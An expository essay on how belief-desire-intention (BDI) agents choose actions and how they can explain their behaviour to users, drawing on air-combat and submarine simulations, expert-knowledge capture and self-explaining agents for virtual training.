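# Explaining the Behaviour of Belief-Desire-Intention Agents to Users

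## How a BDI agent chooses an action and what counts as explaining it

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a computer program that selects its actions by matching stored plans to its current goals and beliefs. A belief is a statement about the world or about itself that the agent holds true, and it may be false. A goal is a state or task the agent is pursuing, which some writers call a "desire". A plan is a recipe a programmer has written in advance, and an intention is a plan the agent has committed to and is carrying out. Engineers have used the design since the 1980s for work in which conditions change while the program runs. In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) list space shuttle diagnosis, telecommunications management and air-combat modelling among its applications, and describe at length a system for sequencing arriving aircraft that was then on trial at Sydney airport.

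The vocabulary of BDI agents comes from the way people talk about one another. People might explain why a colleague has gone out by saying, for example, that she wanted coffee and thought the machine was broken. Philosophers call this folk psychology. Because a BDI program contains items labelled "belief" and "goal", its builders have long expected that it could explain its behaviour in words that non-programmers would understand. To judge whether they are right, we need to know how such a program chooses an action and what kind of answer people want when they ask why somebody did something.

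### The decision cycle

The BDI design goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman's 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*. Bratman describes practical reasoning as weighing considerations for and against competing options in light of what one wants and believes. The textbook *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems* divides this reasoning into deliberation, which is deciding what state of affairs to bring about, and means-ends reasoning, which is deciding how to bring it about. Deliberation ends in an intention, which Bratman held does not reduce to beliefs and desires. For example, someone who has decided to go to a coffee shop stops weighing the alternatives and starts getting ready to go, such as by looking for a coat.

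Rao and Georgeff make an engineering argument for storing intentions. A program that sequences aircraft could recalculate the best landing order whenever the wind changes, as decision theory recommends, but it would spend its time calculating while the aircraft kept flying. It could also run its first schedule to the end, as ordinary software would, but that schedule might become impossible. Storing an intention allows a middle course. Their sequencing agent keeps to its landing order until it believes that all the aircraft have landed or that the next one can no longer make its slot. It does not reconsider the order when the wind shifts but every slot is still achievable.

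The cycle that puts this into practice has stayed largely the same through thirty years of languages and platforms, according to the survey by de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, *BDI Agent Architectures*. An interpreter, the piece of software that runs the agent, repeats these steps:

1. It gathers new events. Some come from outside, such as a sensor reading or a request from a user; others come from the agent's own plans, which post subgoals as they run.
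2. It updates the agent's beliefs to match what the sensors report.
3. It looks through the plan library for plans whose trigger matches a waiting event.
4. It keeps those whose context condition holds, the context condition being what the agent must believe for a plan to be usable.
5. It commits the agent to one of the plans that remain, which thereby becomes an intention. A plan that answers an outside event starts a new intention. A plan that answers a subgoal goes on top of the intention that posted it, so that an intention is really a stack of plans, the most detailed uppermost.
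6. It executes one step of the topmost plan in some intention: an action in the world, a change to a belief, or a new subgoal. Then the cycle starts again.

When several plans are usable, the interpreter in many BDI languages chooses one arbitrarily or takes whichever comes first in the program text, as de Silva and colleagues note. A programmer who wants the choice to reflect something else, such as how often each plan has worked in the past, must add a mechanism for it. Without one, the only true explanation of why the agent chose one plan over another may be that it came first in the program.

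### A plan and a tree

The scenario that much of this literature uses comes from Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, in *Why Bad Coffee?*. An agent visiting a university needs coffee. A kitchen near the office of a colleague, Ann, has a machine that makes bad coffee for nothing but requires a staff card. Ann keeps a better machine in her office, which the agent can use when she is in. A shop a few buildings away sells very good coffee at a price. In the notation of AgentSpeak, a language for programming BDI agents, one of the agent's plans might look like this:

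```
+!getCoffee : staffCardAvailable
    <- !getStaffCard; goto(kitchen); getCoffee(kitchen).
```

The trigger comes before the colon, the context condition between the colon and the arrow, and the body after the arrow. An exclamation mark denotes a goal, and the plus sign means that the goal has come up. In English, the plan is: "When the goal of getting coffee comes up, and I believe that a staff card is available, get hold of a staff card, then go to the kitchen, then get coffee from the machine there." The agent can perform `goto(kitchen)` and `getCoffee(kitchen)` directly, but `getStaffCard` is a subgoal, so the agent has to find another plan for it on a later turn of the cycle.

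Setting each goal above the ways of achieving it, and each of those above its steps, produces a goal-plan tree:

```
getCoffee (one)
   if staffCardAvailable: getKitchenCoffee (seq)
         getStaffCard (one)
            if ownCard: getOwnCard
            if colleagueAvailable: getOthersCard
         goto(kitchen)
         getCoffee(kitchen)
   if AnnInOffice: getOfficeCoffee (seq)
         goto(office)
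         getPod
         getCoffee(office)
   if haveMoney: getShopCoffee (seq)
         goto(shop)
         pay(shop)
         getCoffee(shop)
```

Actions are at the ends of the branches. Every other node has a type, which *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) labels "one", "seq" or "all". At a "one" node, the agent does one child whose condition it believes to hold. At a "seq" node, it does all the children in the order listed. At an "all" node, it does all of them in any order. The coffee tree has no "all" node, but it would have one if the kitchen plan also called for a mug, since the agent could fetch the mug and the card in either order.

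Suppose the agent has its own card and some money, and Ann is out. The office plan's context condition is false, so only the kitchen and shop plans are applicable. If the agent commits to the kitchen plan, it achieves the subgoal of getting a card by taking its own, then walks to the kitchen and operates the machine. Each action has its own preconditions. For example, the agent can operate the machine only if it is in the kitchen and holds a card, and the two earlier steps ensure both conditions.

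A plan can also fail partway through. If the agent sets out for Ann's office and finds that she has left for a meeting, it fails to get a coffee pod, and the whole office sequence fails too. The failure then passes up to the "one" node at the top, where the agent tries another option, perhaps the shop. The tree does not change when this happens, because it covers everything the agent might do. The execution trace records what the agent actually did during a run, listing its beliefs, goals, chosen plans and actions in time order.

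### How people explain what someone did

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described a strategy for predicting behaviour. We treat a thing as rational, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. A person playing chess against a computer does this when she expects it to protect its queen. She doesn't need to know how its circuitry works (the physical stance) or how its program is meant to work (the design stance). Dennett considered the strategy justified when it predicts well, whether or not anything inside the machine resembles a belief.

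A BDI agent has internal data structures that represent its beliefs, desires and intentions. Rao and Georgeff point out that one could specify a system in these terms without building a data structure for each. They built the data structures anyway, partly because identifiable beliefs and goals would be useful when the system had to communicate with people. The sentence "the agent believes that Ann is out" may therefore be an onlooker's interpretation, which is good as long as it predicts the agent's behaviour, or a report of an entry in the agent's belief base, which is correct only if the entry is there. A user cannot tell from the wording which is meant.

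Dennett's account concerns prediction. For explanation, BDI researchers have drawn on the psychologist Bertram Malle, whose theory starts by distinguishing what people do on purpose from what happens to them. People explain unintentional behaviour by citing a simple cause, as in "the agent spilled the coffee because the floor was wet". They explain intentional acts in three further ways, which Thellman and de Graaf list in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction* as reasons, causal history of reasons and enabling factors.

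Reasons are the considerations in light of which the agent decided to act. Malle counts beliefs, desires and valuings (likes and preferences) as reasons. A causal history explains where the reasons came from, but was not part of the agent's own thinking. Knobe and Malle illustrate the difference with Jessie, who punishes her son. She may well have thought that he broke the window and that she should therefore punish him, which would make that belief a reason. Her being a tyrant may also help explain the punishment, but only as causal history, because she certainly did not think that she was a tyrant and should therefore punish him. Enabling factors explain how an intended act succeeded, for example because the agent had the skill or the door was unlocked.

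All of these have counterparts in the coffee scenario. "I wanted kitchen coffee and believed a card was available" gives reasons, "a programmer put the kitchen plan in the library" gives causal history, and "the machine accepted the card" gives an enabling factor. The categories do not fit perfectly, because a context condition such as the availability of a card is both something the agent checked and something that made the plan possible. They fit less well when the interpreter takes the first usable plan in the file. The order of the file then explains why the agent went to the kitchen instead of the shop, but that order is not one of the agent's beliefs, goals or preferences, so an explanation limited to reasons would have to invent one for that choice.

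Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reports an argument by Maartje de Graaf and Malle that because people assign human-like traits to artificial agents, they will expect explanations in the framework they use for human behaviour. Thellman and de Graaf add that people spontaneously apply the same explanatory tools to robots as to human beings. Folk psychology is therefore a sensible starting point for wording an explanation, but it does not determine which of an agent's many beliefs and goals the explanation should mention.

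### Why beliefs are harder to read off an action than goals

An agent's goals are easier to infer from its behaviour than its beliefs are. Suppose the coffee agent walks to the shop, pays and comes back with a cup. A user can see that it wanted coffee and believed it had money. But the user can't tell what it believed about the other options, because it could have acted the same way whether or not it thought a staff card was available, and whether it thought Ann was in or out.

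Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues work through two of these cases. If the kitchen was available but Ann was out, the explanation for choosing the shop is that the agent had money, Ann was not in her office, and the agent preferred the shop's coffee to the kitchen's. If every option was available, the explanation is that the agent had money and preferred the shop's coffee to coffee from either the kitchen or the office. An onlooker would have seen the same behaviour in both cases. The actions are all on the branch the agent took, but many of the beliefs that led to that choice concern other branches. Davies and Esfandiari's *Ex-Plan* likewise starts from the observation that a BDI agent's decisions can be difficult to interpret from its behaviour alone.

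Timing adds to the difficulty. An agent may adopt the shop plan because Ann is out and still be following it when she returns. Anyone who then sees Ann at her desk and the agent on its way to the shop will probably guess wrong about what the agent believed when it set off.

Explanations that involve "not" need careful wording. In many BDI languages, the belief base holds only positive facts, and the agent implicitly believes that Ann is not in her office whenever it has no record that she is and cannot derive it. "I believed Ann was out" and "I had no information about Ann" can therefore describe the same program state, but a person who heard the first would reasonably assume that the agent had checked.

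With robots, people also have to guess what the machine can perceive. Thellman and de Graaf call this the perceptual belief problem. A robot senses the world differently from a human, and people may not readily understand its perspective. People may also overestimate a robot's mental abilities. In an online experiment they ran, 155 participants watched a video in which a person distracted a humanoid robot called Pepper and moved a ball from under one cup to under another. Nineteen per cent said the robot behaved as it did because it believed the human was deceiving it, though the researchers say that robots arguably do not act on such beliefs about other minds.

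Goals can still be hard to identify. An agent that has just started towards the kitchen might want coffee or a glass of water, and Thellman and de Graaf point out that identifying the specific desire behind an action takes broad common-sense knowledge. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the goal and the belief are about equally easy to supply. A boy opened the window because he believed someone was outside, or because he wanted to see who was outside. A listener told either reason can infer the other because she knows what a boy at a window can hear, but she knows much less about what a robot's microphones can detect.

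### Intelligible, useful, faithful

An explanation is intelligible if its audience can follow it. It is useful if it helps them with a task, such as predicting the agent's next move, catching a mistake or deciding whether to rely on the agent. It is faithful if the factors it cites actually determined the agent's choice in the run being explained. Building a program out of beliefs and goals does not necessarily give its explanations all three properties.

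In this example, a coffee agent's interpreter uses the first plan in the file whose context condition holds, which is the plan for going to the shop. The explanation "I went to the shop because Ann was out" is clear but unfaithful, even if Ann was out, because the agent would have gone anyway. A printout of every event, belief and plan in the run would be faithful, but most people couldn't read it. "I wanted coffee" is clear and true, but it doesn't help someone who has just watched the agent carry a cup back.

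An unfaithful explanation can also be useful. A user who is told that the agent prefers good coffee will correctly predict its trips to the shop until somebody reorders its plans, even though the program contains no such preference.

Research on explanation supports treating these properties separately. Sado and colleagues cite work by Hase and Bansal on whether explanations help users predict what a system will do. It found that the explanations users considered good were not necessarily the helpful ones. Winikoff likewise distinguishes whether people prefer an explanation from whether it is effective, because they may prefer the less effective one. Sado and colleagues also describe "post-hoc" techniques, which produce an explanation without necessarily following the reasoning that led to the decision. Such an explanation may read just like one that does follow it, so asking users what they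 think of it will not establish whether it is faithful.

Checking whether an explanation is faithful requires the agent's own record. Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues argue in *AgentSpeaX* that explanations should come from the execution trace, so that they account for what the agent did at runtime rather than what its plans suggest it should have done. The distinction matters most when an agent uses a plan more than once. If the coffee agent goes to the kitchen with its own card in the morning and a colleague's in the afternoon, the goal-plan tree is the same both times. When the user asks about the second cup, only a timestamped record can show which card the agent had that afternoon.

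## The claim that domain experts can follow an agent built from goals and plans

Builders of BDI agents have claimed that experts who cannot program can help to write an agent for their job, check what it will do and correct it. They base this claim on how experts describe their work. A fighter pilot explaining how she handles an attack is likely to describe what she is trying to achieve, what she looks for in the situation and what procedure she follows. These correspond to a BDI program's goals, context conditions and plans, so an analyst can turn her answer into a program without much translation, and she can read the result and point out mistakes.

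Emma Norling, who has built BDI models of human experts, argued in *Folk Psychology for Human Modelling* (2004) that domain experts can follow an agent built from goals and plans. Adam and Gaudou, in *BDI agents in social simulations*, quote her as writing that the match between BDI concepts and experts' own terms "facilitated knowledge capture, representation and debugging", and they extend the claim to anyone who has to understand the finished model. Cognitive science architectures such as ACT-R describe the mind in low-level terms like memory chunks, whereas BDI uses the concepts in which people consciously think and talk. *Modelling Bushfire Evacuation Behaviours* (2019) describes the BDI approach as capturing "how people think about how people think". On this view, experts need only describe their decisions in terms of goals and plans, even if their brains don't really work that way.

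### Fighter tactics, from Fortran to plans

The main case is air combat simulation, which defence organisations use to choose equipment, compare tactics and train pilots. Such a simulation needs a way to make each simulated pilot's decisions. *Simulating Fighter Pilots* (Heinze, Papasimeon and colleagues, 2008) reports that Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation (DSTO) has had a research programme on agents for this purpose since 1990.

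An early simulator called PACAUS used tactics written in Fortran, a procedural language in which a programmer writes out the steps in the order the computer should take them. Evertsz, Thangarajah and colleagues (2015) say in *Agent Oriented Modelling of Tactical Decision Making* that frustration with this approach led to the use of dMARS, a BDI language. Part of the difficulty was presumably that a pilot may have to break off an attack at almost any moment, so a procedural program needs a check for danger at every point where that could happen. In a BDI program, the response to danger can be a separate plan with its own trigger, so a programmer can change the response without changing the attack plan.

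Rao and Murray (1994), in *Multi-Agent Mental-State Recognition and its Application to Air-Combat Modelling*, give the example of a simulated pilot leading a pair of aircraft against an enemy pair. The goal of intercepting the enemy triggers the pilot's interception plan, whose context condition is the belief that the enemy is flying in formation. The plan's body offers two manoeuvres. In a cut-off intercept, the two aircraft stay together, move out to one side of the enemy and attack when they are in range. In a pincer intercept, they separate and attack from both sides. If the pilot notices four more enemy aircraft approaching, it may abandon the interception and evade them.

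A real pilot could follow that description and object to it, perhaps by saying that the enemy's formation is the wrong thing to check. But the description is an English paraphrase of the plan, which is written in a notation of logical formulas and branching graphs that a pilot would first have to learn.

In *The Potential for Intelligent Software Agents in Defence Simulation*, Lucas and Goss (1999) attribute the success of the early applications partly to how easily the people running the studies could set up tactics and modify them for each one. Lucas worked for the company that sold JACK, a later BDI language, and Goss worked for DSTO. Their report is informed testimony from a supplier and a customer, but it gives no figures for how long a change took in either kind of language or how many mistakes experts caught.

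There is also little record of what pilots read. In *What Should the Agent Know?*, Norling (2008) observes that reports on such models, including DSTO's air mission simulation SWARMM, focus on the application and its success. Reports on models that use BDI agents often mention the natural fit with experts' language but not how the builders gathered the experts' knowledge. The claim that pilots could read and correct the plans therefore rests on the developers' word, though pilots may well have done so.

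Domain experts would not have found the code of the period easy to follow. JACK is an extension of the programming language Java. In *Light-Weight Intelligent Software Agents in Simulation*, Busetta, Rönnquist and colleagues (1999) print a sample in which two agents only send each other messages, and advise that it can be "passed over by those not familiar with Java". A graphical version for analysts without Java training was still only planned.

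### What experts leave out

Norling's 2008 paper describes a way of turning an expert's account into a set of plans. She interviewed expert players of Quake 2, a game in which players hunt one another through a building or landscape, using a method psychologists developed to find out why people do each part of a task. She watched three volunteers play a tournament, found that one lacked the expertise she needed, and built models of the other two. The first interviews covered the phases of a game and the player's goals in each. In later ones, she posed situations, such as hearing a fight nearby without being able to see it.

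The method works, she argues, because "people naturally discuss their reasoning in these terms". One player explained that someone at the top of a lift shaft can hear the lift start, and should begin throwing grenades into it at once. In AgentSpeak, the resulting plan might look like this:

```
+heard(lift) : atTop(lift) & have(grenades)
    <- throwGrenades(lift).
```

The trigger has no exclamation mark because it is a new belief, not a goal. Nearly all of the plan comes from the player's words. The analyst has to add the condition about having grenades, which any player would take for granted.

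In a second trick, the player would run across the lift to start it, then race round and shoot whoever was throwing grenades into it. This time Norling had to go back and ask whether the player simply assumed somebody would be there or used other information to decide. The player had not thought to mention this, although the answer belongs in the plan's context condition.

Experts can also use the same word to mean different things. One of Norling's players tried to keep their health above about 60 per cent, while another would leave a fight at around 25 per cent. Both might approve a plan that reads "if health is low, retreat", even though its threshold for "low" would be wrong for one of them. An expert checking a plan in familiar language therefore needs to see what number "low" stands for.

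Experts cannot put some of what they do into words. The players talked about moving to a doorway but never mentioned the constant small mouse corrections that got them there. Norling says that experts are not reliable sources for such subconscious processes, and that the modeller must find the information elsewhere.

She also thought that a plain BDI agent was missing things that affect human decisions. Norling and Ritter (2004) designed COJACK, an extension of JACK with parameters that alter an agent's reasoning and actions. Performance then differs between agents, and the same agent's performance varies with internal and external factors. They conclude that other architectures will also need to represent a body, its interaction with the environment and the passage of time. Such additions would make a simulated pilot more lifelike, but its plans would explain less of its behaviour. If the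 pilot turns late because a parameter has slowed its reactions, no belief or goal in the plan library accounts for the delay.

### From code to diagrams

Some developers who accepted that experts think in goals and plans concluded that the experts should not have to read code. Reichel, Hochgeschwender and Voos (2008), in *OpCog*, were developing software for unmanned aircraft that search an area for missile sites. They chose BDI partly because operators would need to understand what the aircraft were doing, but judged that the formal languages for writing beliefs, goals and plans were difficult for them. They therefore drew the goals as a hierarchy, with labels for their order. "Before" means that the aircraft must achieve one goal before pursuing another, such as forming a team before maintaining it. "Always" means that a goal must stay achieved, so if the team loses an aircraft, the others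 must re-form before continuing the search. The developers report that people can easily understand and refine the diagram, but this is again their own judgement.

Evertsz and colleagues developed a fuller notation, the Tactics Development Framework (TDF), with DSTO analysts who simulate submarine warfare. These analysts had more than 15 years' experience of agent-based simulation, worked closely with military experts and wrote their tactics in JACK. Even so, it was not unusual for an analyst to write a model from scratch instead of trying to understand a colleague's. Because the analysts were so well prepared to read plans, this is strong evidence against the claim that plans are readable simply because they are plans.

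A TDF design has three main parts. The first is a goal structure, a goal-plan tree with extra conditions. The example for an incoming torpedo looks like this in outline:

```
Handle Incoming Torpedo (or)
   [suspend if torpedo off course, resume if on course]
   1. Evade Torpedo  [if no countermeasures remaining]
   2. (and)
         Deploy Countermeasures (concurrent)
               Launch Pair of Jammers
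               Launch Decoy
         Evade Torpedo
```

The submarine considers the numbered options in order. If it has no countermeasures, it tries to get away. Otherwise it launches the jammers and the decoy at the same time and then tries to get away. If the torpedo veers off course, the submarine suspends the whole goal and resumes it if the torpedo comes back. Evertsz and colleagues say that such conditions usually lie deep in the code.

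The second part is a set of plan diagrams, which are flowcharts of the steps for achieving a goal. The third is a form for each tactic, which lists its objective, the event that triggers it, the situations it suits, its outcomes and any restrictions that must hold throughout. The designers chose words they expected experts to find natural, such as "objective" instead of "top-level goal".

They also ran a small comprehension test, the only measurement among these reports. It compared TDF with UML, the standard family of diagrams for software design. Ten senior and postgraduate computer science students, all very familiar with UML, studied a design for an unmanned aircraft that had to find and photograph a convoy. The design included search patterns, no-fly zones and responses to low cloud, lack of fuel and an incoming missile. Five students saw it in TDF, after a 15-minute introduction to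 the notation, and five saw it in UML. All ten could look at the diagrams while answering 15 multiple-choice questions about what the aircraft would do in particular situations.

The TDF group answered 82.4 per cent of the questions correctly on average and the UML group 66.4 per cent, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.025, one-tailed) of between two and three questions. Both groups took about 13 and a half minutes. Evertsz and colleagues had kept interruptions in the design to a minimum. They suggest that a more complicated design would have widened the gap, because UML diagrams must show every possible interruption explicitly.

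The result is good evidence that a reader can predict behaviour from a diagram of goals and plans, and some evidence that such diagrams work better than a familiar alternative. With five people in each group, the size of the advantage is very uncertain. The participants were also unsuited to testing the claim about experts, because they knew about software but not military flying, the reverse of what a pilot would know. The submarine analysts did try TDF on their own simulations, which were too sensitive for the researchers to see, and wrote that it was likely to be very useful. Their opinion is encouraging because they are the intended users, but it is only a prediction of how useful TDF will be.

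### Reading a design and understanding an action

All this concerns people who study an agent's design before it runs. The submarine analysts need this kind of understanding because they run a simulation thousands of times to estimate how often a tactic succeeds. They cannot inspect every run, so they have to know how the agents will behave in general.

A user who wants to know why an agent took a particular action needs more than a diagram of its goals and plans. A submarine commander might read and approve the torpedo diagram, then see the simulated submarine turn and flee. The submarine may have run out of countermeasures, may wrongly believe it has, or may already have launched them and moved on to the next step. The commander knows far better than a novice what to ask, but can't tell from the diagram which of these happened, because it is the same in all three cases.

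An operator watched Reichel and colleagues' simulated aircraft carry out test missions, and the aircraft generally met the requirements. The developers considered the goal diagram easy to read, but in larger scenarios the aircraft's combined behaviour was so complex that they found it difficult to evaluate. They proposed a way of visualising the behaviour as future work. The builders of another set of simulated fighter pilots added a component, Debrief, to answer questions after a mission. A later study asked navy instructors which explanations of single actions they preferred.

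Widespread use of BDI software also does not settle whether domain experts can follow these agents. Noorunnisa (2025), in *An extended Belief-Desire-Intention Model for Human-Agent Collaboration*, points out that developers have used BDI frameworks in large military simulations and in control systems for unmanned aircraft, but that the frameworks were designed for agents acting alone and do not address collaboration with people.

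### When the plan library grows

A reader can follow one plan, or a tree the size of the torpedo example. But a working agent may have many plans and several intentions in progress at once, any of which may interrupt another or undo its work. The behaviour they produce together may be hard to follow even when each plan is clear. Evertsz and colleagues accept this objection, writing that sudden switches between tasks can make BDI programs hard to understand, debug and maintain, and that their analysts' earlier design methods had not kept up as the code grew.

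In their example, an analyst wants to combine a tactic that requires the submarine to stay submerged throughout with another that involves surfacing. If the surfacing action is deep in the second tactic's tree, somebody who reads only the top-level plans will probably miss it.

The TDF forms are meant to put the relevant facts where a reader will see them. "Remain submerged" appears as a restriction of the first tactic and surfacing as an outcome of the second, so a reader can see the conflict without searching either tree. This is a reasonable way to handle conflicts that somebody has foreseen. However, it depends on the analyst filling in the forms completely, and a comprehension test with one simplified design cannot show how well it works for a large collection of tactics.

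The forms and diagrams are also separate from the program that runs. Evertsz and colleagues describe a plan diagram as pseudo-code, and their tool turns a design into a skeleton of JACK code that programmers complete by hand. A programmer could then add a surfacing action without recording it on the form, and an expert who checked only the form would not see the change.

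## The view that an agent can explain itself from the goals and beliefs it acted on

A trainee who works with BDI agents in a simulation has much the same problem as the submarine commander, but less expertise to solve it. Suppose she leads a firefighting team, orders a virtual teammate to wait outside a burning house, and sees it go in. The teammate may have misunderstood her or disobeyed on purpose. Until she knows which, she can't tell whether to speak more clearly next time or give a better order.

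Maaike Harbers worked on this problem in the Netherlands between 2009 and 2011 with Karel van den Bosch, John-Jules Meyer and Joost Broekens. In *Self-Explaining Agents in Virtual Training*, Harbers proposed agents that explain their behaviour when the trainee reviews the exercise. A human instructor could explain it, but training centres use virtual characters because experts are scarce. Harbers, Broekens and colleagues point out in *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models* that relying on instructors would bring the shortage back. Their solution was to have the program that generates an agent's behaviour also record the goals and beliefs behind each action, and to build explanations from that record.

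The reason for an action can matter even when the action is sensible. A virtual firefighter might search a basement because his commander told him to, or on his own initiative. If it was his own idea, the commander may not know he is there and may give an order that puts him in danger.

### From a task analysis to a log

The method starts with hierarchical task analysis, which breaks a job into tasks, subtasks and actions. Experts in the job describe how they do the work and what a trainee would need to have explained, while programmers know which agent languages can represent it. Each subtask gets an adoption condition, which specifies when the agent may take it on. Harbers and her colleagues then treat the tasks as goals and the adoption conditions as beliefs. This produces a goal hierarchy, which is another name for a goal-plan tree. It uses the "all", "seq" and "one" relations of the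 coffee tree, plus an "if" relation for a subgoal that the agent pursues only when it holds certain beliefs.

Programmers then write the hierarchy in a BDI language. The group used 2APL for its firefighters and GOAL for a virtual cook. As Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer (2010), in *A Methodology for Developing Self-explaining Agents for Virtual Training*, argue, a language that represents an agent's reasoning explicitly makes it possible to obtain explanations in terms of beliefs and goals. Simplified rules for a firefighter look like this:

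```
handleIncident <- explosionDanger | extinguishFire
handleIncident <- victim          | saveVictim
handleIncident <- fire            | extinguishFire
```

The goal comes before the arrow, the required belief between the arrow and the bar, and the plan after the bar. The interpreter uses the first rule whose belief the agent holds. An agent that believes there is both a victim and a danger of explosion therefore fights the fire first, because an explosion could claim many more victims.

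A record of this choice can include the agent's goal of handling the incident and its belief about the explosion, but not the fact that it puts preventing an explosion before rescuing a victim, because that priority exists only in the order of the lines. A designer who wants the agent to explain its priorities has to write them down separately.

The agent also needs a memory, because users ask about actions after the beliefs and goals behind them have changed. If the agent's own program keeps a log of its actions, an interruption can come between an action and its entry. A firefighter agent might put out a fire, leave to rescue someone before logging this, and later try to put out the same fire again. If the program makes the entry first, an interrupted action would count as done. 2APL allows both problems to be avoided by joining the action and its entry in an "atomic" plan, which the interpreter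 runs without a break.

Alternatively, the interpreter can keep the log, which means modifying the agent platform. In *AgentSpeaX*, Winikoff and colleagues do this for Jason, a widely used platform for AgentSpeak programs. They extend two of its standard components to record what happens, so a programmer only has to select the extended versions. Either way, logging takes computing time. *Self-Explaining Cognitive Agents*, a page on the GOAL developers' website, warns that in a real-time system the delay may affect the agent's behaviour.

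An answer based on a correct log can still be misleading. Suppose a firefighter goes to a house to fight a fire, notices a victim when he gets there and carries her out. When asked why he went to the house, he says he wanted to extinguish the fire. That is true, but a trainee who has just watched the rescue may conclude that he had not seen the victim. A better answer would add that he changed his goal after arriving.

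### Five answers to one question

The reasons for a single action can reach to the top of the hierarchy. When a firefighter agent uses foam, the full explanation is that it wanted to handle the incident, believed there was a fire, therefore wanted to extinguish it, and used foam because there was no water. Everyone on the team knows about the incident and can see the fire, so one version of the group's agent mentioned only the lack of water.

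Harbers and colleagues also define simpler rules that each take one kind of element from a fixed position relative to the action. In their names, "G" stands for a goal, "B" for a belief, and the number for how many levels above the action to look. We can see how they differ in the earlier run where Ann was out and the coffee agent, which also had money for the shop, took its own staff card to the kitchen. This time, the agent could have borrowed a colleague's card instead. The user asks, "Why did you get your own staff card?"

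| Type | What it selects | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| G+1 | The goal directly above the action | "I wanted a staff card." |
| G+2 | The goal two levels above the action | "I wanted coffee from the kitchen." |
| B+1 | The belief that allowed the agent to adopt the action | "I believed that I had a card of my own." |
| B+2 | The belief that allowed it to adopt the goal above the action | None, because the tree has no condition there |
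| Gnext | The goal or action that comes next | "I was going to the kitchen next." |

The G+1 answer is true but useless to someone who has just watched the agent pick up a card. It adds little because developers have to draw the hierarchy so that each goal has only one kind of relation to its children. The kitchen plan is a sequence, but there are two ways to get a card, so the developer has to insert the goal `getStaffCard` to represent that choice. This goal does little more than name what the two options have in common.

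Harbers and colleagues give the example of someone who takes money and then either cycles or drives to the shop to buy ingredients. The developer has to insert a goal of going to the shop, so G+1 produces "I cycle to the shop because I want to go to the shop". G+2 skips the inserted goal and gives the purpose of the trip, buying ingredients. It does the same for the staff card.

Explaining an action by the goal two levels above it (G+2) isn't always better than using the goal directly above it (G+1). If the user asks why the agent went to the kitchen, the G+1 answer is "because I wanted coffee from the kitchen". The G+2 answer is "because I wanted coffee", which would explain a trip to the shop equally well. The choice should therefore depend on the goal directly above the action. If that goal is a "one" node, where the agent chooses between options, G+2 is likely to be more informative.

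The user learns from the B+1 answer that the agent didn't need to borrow a card, which the goals don't show. On its own, the answer is odd, since people don't usually fetch things merely because they own them. It works well combined with G+2: "I wanted coffee from the kitchen, and I believed that I had a card of my own." After studying which explanations people prefer, the group came to recommend this combination for choices of this kind.

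B+2 returns nothing because getting a card is the first step of the kitchen plan and has no condition of its own. The belief that a staff card was available is a condition on the kitchen plan, one level higher. Harbers and colleagues suggest filling such gaps with background beliefs, which the agent always holds. The developer could add "the kitchen machine needs a staff card" as a condition on getting one. The agent would behave as before, but it could now tell a visitor about this requirement, which she may not know.

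Gnext is the least satisfactory answer here because it explains an action by what comes next, whether or not the action makes that next step possible. It would explain getting the card by the walk to the kitchen, but the agent needs the card to operate the machine there. In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff and colleagues avoid this problem by citing a later action only if it depends on the effect of the earlier one. Gnext works better when the next step is also the purpose, as when a firefighter goes to the head officer to report new information.

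### What the user may be asking

These answers differ partly because "why did you do this?" can mean several things. Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer, in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Agent Behavior*, divide it into five questions:

- What goal was the agent trying to achieve?
- Why did it want to achieve that goal?
- Why does the action achieve it?
- Why did the agent act at that moment?
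- Why did it do this and not something else?

In the staff card example, G+1 gives the agent's goal, and G+2 explains why it had that goal. The background belief about the machine explains why getting a card helps. A B+1 belief can explain the timing if it is about something that just happened, such as an alarm. But none of the types explains why the agent took its own card instead of borrowing one, because the hierarchy contains no preference between the two.

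Winikoff's algorithm gives a fuller answer to the same question in the same circumstances. It returns six factors: the agent wanted kitchen coffee, had its own card, believed a staff card was available, believed Ann was not in her office, preferred its own card to a colleague's, and preferred the kitchen to the shop. G+2 and B+1 supply the first two, and a rule that reached one level higher than B+2 would supply the third. No rule of this kind could supply the other three, however high it reached, because they concern options the agent did not take.

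Winikoff describes the earlier method of Harbers and colleagues as a set of fixed patterns and not a general algorithm, which is fair. He also says it is not linked to the evidence on how people explain themselves. That seems too harsh, since Harbers and colleagues cite Malle's work as a reason for using beliefs and goals. However, they note that his theory does not specify when people cite beliefs and when they cite goals, so they could not use it to select from an agent's many beliefs and goals.

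### Why use one model for acting and explaining

The group argues for explaining an action from the model that produced it mainly because the same behaviour can have different causes. Debrief, the component that answered questions about simulated fighter pilots, had no access to a pilot's actual beliefs and inferred what they must have been. This may produce a sensible explanation, but it can't reliably distinguish a firefighter who was sent to the basement from one who decided to go, which an agent can do if it stored its reason at the time.

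A separate explainer also depends on what the simulation provides. One training system, XAI, could report a character's location and health but not its motives. Its successor could report motives if the simulation represented them, but simulations often did not. In the worst case, as Harbers and colleagues observe, a simulation contains only procedural rules, and somebody has to build a second description of the characters' behaviour by hand. That description can then stop matching the program, as the submarine analysts' forms could.

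Broekens, Harbers and colleagues acknowledge in *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents* that using one model for both behaviour and explanation may not produce very good explanations, although developers need nothing beyond the agent itself. Adding information just for explanation lets developers refine the answers but requires more modelling.

In practice the group did some of both. Earlier research on expert systems, programs that give advice such as a medical diagnosis, had found that designers must include the information an explanation needs even when the program can work without it. Background beliefs are an example. The wording of goals also matters, because a label meant only for the programmer becomes part of an answer to a trainee. When a virtual job applicant gave useless explanations in a negotiation exercise, the developers replaced its goals with more personal ones without changing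 its behaviour. The explanations come from the agent's own model, but their quality depends on whether the designer has thought about what users will ask.

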